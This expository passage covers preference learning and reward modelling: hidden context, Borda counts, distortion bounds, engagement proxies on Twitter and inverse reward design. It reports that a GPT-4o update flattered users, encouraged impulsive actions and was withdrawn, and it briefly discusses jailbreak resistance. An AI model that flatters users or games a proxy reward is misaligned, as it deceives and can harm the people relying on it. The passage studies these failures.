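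More detailed instructions help, but developers sometimes combine answers to different questions. In a data set from the AI company Anthropic, some raters picked the more helpful and honest reply, and others picked the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both sets of choices isn't given the question each rater was answering. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input. Other examples are the rater's identity and the way she interprets her instructions, which could include the reading of utility she has in mind.

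### Counting votes

Suppose 60% of users value reply A at 1 and reply B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 5. Assume for now that these numbers measure utility in a common unit. A's average utility is 0.6 and B's is 2.0, so a utilitarian who has to give everyone the same reply should choose B.

What a reward model learns depends on how reliably people pick the reply they value more.

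| How people choose | A's share of the votes | Reply with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Without error | 60% | A |
| With errors, as in the Bradley-Terry model | 44% | B |
| The same, but ten times as sensitive to noise | 47% | B |

If people choose without error, each vote shows only which reply the voter values more. The reward model scores A, the majority's choice, about 0.41 higher.

In the second row, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Members of the majority gain only 1 from A, so they pick it 73% of the time. Members of the minority gain 5 from B, and they pick it 99.3% of the time. A's share of all choices is therefore 0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.007, or about 44%. The reward model correctly ranks B above A, but it scores B only 0.24 higher, while the true difference in average utility is 1.4.

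Adding more noise brings the model closer to the truth. The fitted difference in the third row is about 0.136, or 1.36 after multiplying by ten to allow for the noise. If people instead became about 1.6 times as sensitive to differences in value as in the second row, A would score higher. So hiring more careful raters could give a developer a reward model that tracks average utility less well.

This assumes that everyone is equally prone to error. If the minority just pay more attention to the buttons, the model will overstate the strength of their feelings. The frequency of mistakes then provides a common unit only by convention, much as the zero-one rule did.

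Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with more than two replies, unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the reward model ranks replies by their Borda count. This measure from voting theory is the average share of comparisons that each reply wins. Suppose people choose without error, and we add reply C, a slightly worse version of B that everyone ranks just below it.

- A beats B and C 60% of the time each, so its average is 60%.
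- B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 70%.
- C beats A 40% of the time and never beats B, so its average is 20%.

B now has the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. If we had added a slightly worse version of A instead, A would have won by 80% to 40%. Adding C produces the utilitarian answer, but only because of which replies the developers chose to compare.

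A Borda count replaces a reply's value to a person with its position in her ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when people choose without error, a reply's Borda count is its average percentile across people, with each person ranking all the replies by how much she values them. This resembles the convention that Greaves and Lederman criticised, which treated moving up three places as an equal gain for everyone.

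In one of their hypothetical examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students about university. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This spares most students a small annoyance, but poorer students may miss out on a place at university as a result. However, if people's values differ from the average only by random amounts that follow the same pattern for every reply, the reward model ranks the replies by average utility. A rule that gives less weight to extreme preferences could also be safer when those preferences are dangerous.

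Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons like these. Their result covers disagreement about what utility is, as well as disagreement between people. Suppose that everyone has the same values, but 60% of the votes are based on how pleasant a reply is and 40% on how good it is. On pleasantness, A scores 1 and B scores 0, while on quality A scores 0 and B scores 5. The votes are the same as before, but a developer who reads 2.0 and 0.6 as average utilities is averaging pleasantness with quality, using weights that depend on how the raters interpreted the question.

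### How much utility the votes can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average utility developers can lose by learning only from comparisons. They call the loss distortion, and define it as

distortion = (highest average utility available) / (average utility achieved)

In the example, giving everyone A has a distortion of 2.0/0.6, or about 3.3. Gölz and colleagues put every utility between 0 and 1, and write *β* for how reliably people choose the reply they value more. When *β* is 1, someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time. When *β* is 5, she picks it 99.3% of the time. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

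(*β*/2) × (1 + e^(−*β*)) / (1 − e^(−*β*))

when there are many possible replies.

| *β* | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The proof uses a case in which the votes contain no information. Suppose *β* is 5 and about 2.5% of users value one special reply at 1 and all the others at 0. Everybody else values the special reply at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The small group nearly always votes for the special reply, while everybody else votes almost at random, with a slight lean against it. These effects cancel, so every comparison splits fifty-fifty. The special reply has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but nobody could identify it from the votes.

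Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat in a vote, without scoring the replies. RLHF does worse, especially when developers keep the trained model close to the original one. Suppose that *β* is 10, that this restriction leaves only replies *a* and *b* in practical use, and that comparisons of each with a third reply, *c*, vastly outnumber direct comparisons between the two. Nearly everyone values *c* at 1, *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0, but two people in 10,000 value *b* at 1 and both *a* and *c* at 0. Both *a* and *b* almost always lose to *c*, but *b* loses slightly less often because those two people favour it. The reward model therefore scores *b* higher than *a*, although *b* has a five-hundredth of the average utility.

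This case is contrived because it requires developers to collect votes mostly about replies that the trained model will hardly ever give. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF can be when the replies voted on match the ones the model gives. The ratios also depend on where the zero of utility is set. If every reply in the fifty-fifty case were worth 0.5 more to everyone, the averages would be about 0.52 and 0.51, and the distortion would fall from 2.53 to 1.03, even though users would lose exactly as much utility as before.

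### Angry tweets

Social media companies have used behaviour as a proxy for much longer. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether users wanted the posts this ranking showed them.

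The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user, and they also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then read all the tweets in random order and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm, in standard deviations |
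|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's sadness | +0.09 |
| Reader's anxiety | +0.12 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological list. An economist who infers preferences from behaviour would conclude that users were better off with the algorithm. Users' stated preferences support that conclusion only slightly for tweets in general, and contradict it for political ones. A hedonist can't reach a verdict without deciding how much happiness makes up for the extra anger, sadness and anxiety. Someone whose list of what makes a life good includes good relations with fellow citizens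 would notice that the algorithm's tweets made readers feel worse about the other side.

These effects are small, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Participants also read every tweet because the researchers asked them to, whereas normally they would scroll past many. But they followed the same accounts in both conditions, so their choice of accounts can't explain the difference.

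Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, offer a model of how engagement and preference can separate. They compare a website to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. With probability *p*, an item appeals to her impulsive side and she moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, her reflective side decides whether to stay. Each item is worth *v* to her reflective side on average until she has had enough, and after every item there is a probability *q* that she still wants more. Her time would be worth *W* per item elsewhere. If she visits the site, then

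expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected number of items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Let *v* be 2 and *W* be 1.

| Content | Items viewed | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer (*q* = 0.89, *p* = 0) | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to stop (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.8) | 9 | 1 |
| Even harder to stop (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.9) | 0 | 0 |

A company that sees only how many items people view can't tell the second row from the third. In the fourth row, a visit would leave the user worse off, so she stays away. As the company's content became harder to stop viewing, engagement would rise and then suddenly collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the company wants its users to be happy, so the problem doesn't depend on greed.

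However, they choose to read utility as only the reflective side's preferences. If the user enjoys the items she views on impulse, a hedonist would add that enjoyment to the total, and the third row might no longer be so bad. So engagement could be a poor proxy for reflective preference but a tolerable one for pleasure. Milli and colleagues found more anger than happiness in readers' reactions on Twitter, which makes it harder for a hedonist to defend engagement as a proxy there.

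The researchers also tried ranking by stated preference, keeping the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty she had rated. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, but mainly because people had rejected tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without the added bias towards the reader's own side. The tie-break improved the result by adding a value that the users' answers alone didn't supply.

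### Thumbs up for flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to the company's account, published in May, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

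The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, and the company trusted the favourable results.

A thumbs-up fits more than one target. If a user shows the model a reckless business plan and it calls the plan brilliant, she may press the button because she enjoys the praise, wanted encouragement, or believes the answer is correct. These reasons usually favour the same reply to a simple factual question, but not when the true answer is unwelcome.

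But ambiguity explains only part of what went wrong. If the woman loses her savings, the flattering answer was bad for her on all three readings, so the button was also a poor measure of each, because it recorded her reaction before the consequences arrived. The case would be a clearer example of ambiguity if the plan did no harm and she went on enjoying undeserved praise. A hedonist might then approve of the model, while a list theorist who counted being deceived as bad would not. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so its account is weaker evidence about the buttons than an experiment that changed only the reward.

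### Treating the objective as evidence

One remedy is inverse reward design, which the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues proposed in 2017. Rather than taking its objective literally, the machine treats it as evidence of what its designer wanted, given the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. In their example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava because there is none where she tests the robot. If the robot later encounters lava, it shouldn't conclude that she is willing to let it cross.

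The reasoning follows Bayes' rule:

P(true goal, given the written objective) ∝ P(written objective, given the true goal) × P(true goal)

A designer is more likely to write an objective if it leads to behaviour that serves her true goal in the situations she considered. Suppose she tells a machine to maximise pleasure, having tested it only on ordinary evenings, when what people enjoy is also what they want and what is good for them. The objective works equally well on all three readings of her goal, so her choice of it doesn't favour any of them. If the machine began by giving each reading a probability of one third, it should still do so. Suppose she also tested it on Nozick's experience machine and was happy with the result. If she was ten times as likely to accept that result if her goal was pleasure as if it was either of the others, the probability of the pleasure reading rises to 10/12,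 or about 83%.

A machine that reasons this way can avoid options that would be terrible on any reading it considers likely. Unlike a machine that searches for pleasure alone, it would turn down the option that scored 20 for pleasure and −20 for preference satisfaction. However, the machine needs the readings as hypotheses before it can be unsure between them, just as the robot needs some way to represent lava as different from dirt and grass. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues tested their method in small simulated worlds, where the designer had a true goal for the robot to infer. If a designer has never settled what she means by "utility", there is no such goal for the machine to infer from what she wrote.

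### Keeping several readings

A reward model could also show that people's choices conflict, instead of reducing them to one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning, which gives each reply a probability distribution over scores. They tested it on Anthropic's data without labels for which question each rater had answered. In one version, the content of the replies accounted for 89% of the variation in scores after training only on the helpfulness data, and 77% after training only on the harmlessness data. Training on both sets lowered the figure to 53%, a sign that something hidden was affecting the choices.

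They then used the ranges to resist jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these requests. Another version of their method preferred it for 32% when it used average scores, but for 13% when it judged each reply by the bottom 1% of its range. It was no worse at recognising helpful replies to harmless requests.

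Caution worked there because a refusal was fairly safe by either standard, while the harmful answer was very bad by one of them. It wouldn't help with replies A and B, because each is worth 0 to a large group of users, so both have the same worst case. The method also doesn't show whether a wide range comes from different people, different readings or careless raters, so someone has to look at the replies to find out.

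If the disagreement is between people, giving them different replies may be better than compromising. In the earlier example, giving A to the 60% who prefer it and B to everyone else would raise average utility from 2.0 to 2.6. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) designed a method that does this for overlapping groups, such as older people and coffee experts. In the long run, it matches Gölz and colleagues' best guarantee for every group at once. When a group's members share a favourite reply that the model can give, that group's distortion approaches 1.

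Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, trained the method on most of the comparisons, and used the remaining people's ratings to measure utility. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under their method and 1.28 under Nash learning. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning, which learns from the whole population's votes, did worse for that group than random choice. In another test, on answers to the question of why the sky is blue, the figures were 1.07 for their method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random answers, but an AI model supplied those ratings.

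The tests support treating groups differently, at least when there are only a few options. They can't show whether the ratings measure utility, because Brodkey and colleagues used the same ratings to generate the votes and to judge the results. A coffee expert may highly rate a coffee that she thinks is excellent but doesn't much enjoy. The method would choose that coffee for her, and the measured distortion would be low.

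Asking users what they meant might reveal such cases, but people don't always recognise what they want. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, show that the options a system offers can affect whether people choose what is best for them. In their example, Alice has three routes to choose from. The first is best for her, but 10% of the time she mistakes the second for it. An assistant that shared her ranking and showed her its top two would leave her making the same mistake. One that ranked the routes differently and offered the first and third would lead her to the best route every time. So offering someone two very different evenings may reveal more about whether they value enjoyment or achievement than offering two similar ones. But Song and colleagues assume that Alice has a true ranking, and someone torn between enjoyment and achievement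 may not have one.

### Waiting for longer-term results

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A company could instead ask people a month later whether the advice helped, or check whether they keep using the service. This would detect the loss of the woman's savings only if she was still using the service and willing to answer.

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, return visits are better evidence of utility than the length of a visit, because the reflective side decides whether to visit. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender system that uses this idea. But a return visit shows only that the user expects some benefit, however small. If the company in the model made its content as hard to stop viewing as it could without driving anyone away, it would raise *p* to 5/6. The user would then view ten items, and her utility would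 fall from 5 to 0. She would still be willing to visit, so a company that relied on return visits would not detect the fall.

Long-term results can also change the conclusions of short studies. Milli and colleagues measured feelings immediately after each tweet. They cite experiments that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds and found no significant effect on hostility between political sides after two weeks to three months. The effects on Twitter may therefore fade, although those experiments couldn't detect changes in what people write once an algorithm rewards anger.

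Waiting improves the measurement of each reading, but it doesn't show which one to use, and it gives the system time to change what people want. A company that supplied Parfit's addict with his drug would see perfect retention, and a satisfaction survey a year later would show that most of his desires had been satisfied. The company would learn that he had preferred not to become an addict only if it had asked him before he started, and it would then have to decide to count that answer over his later ones.
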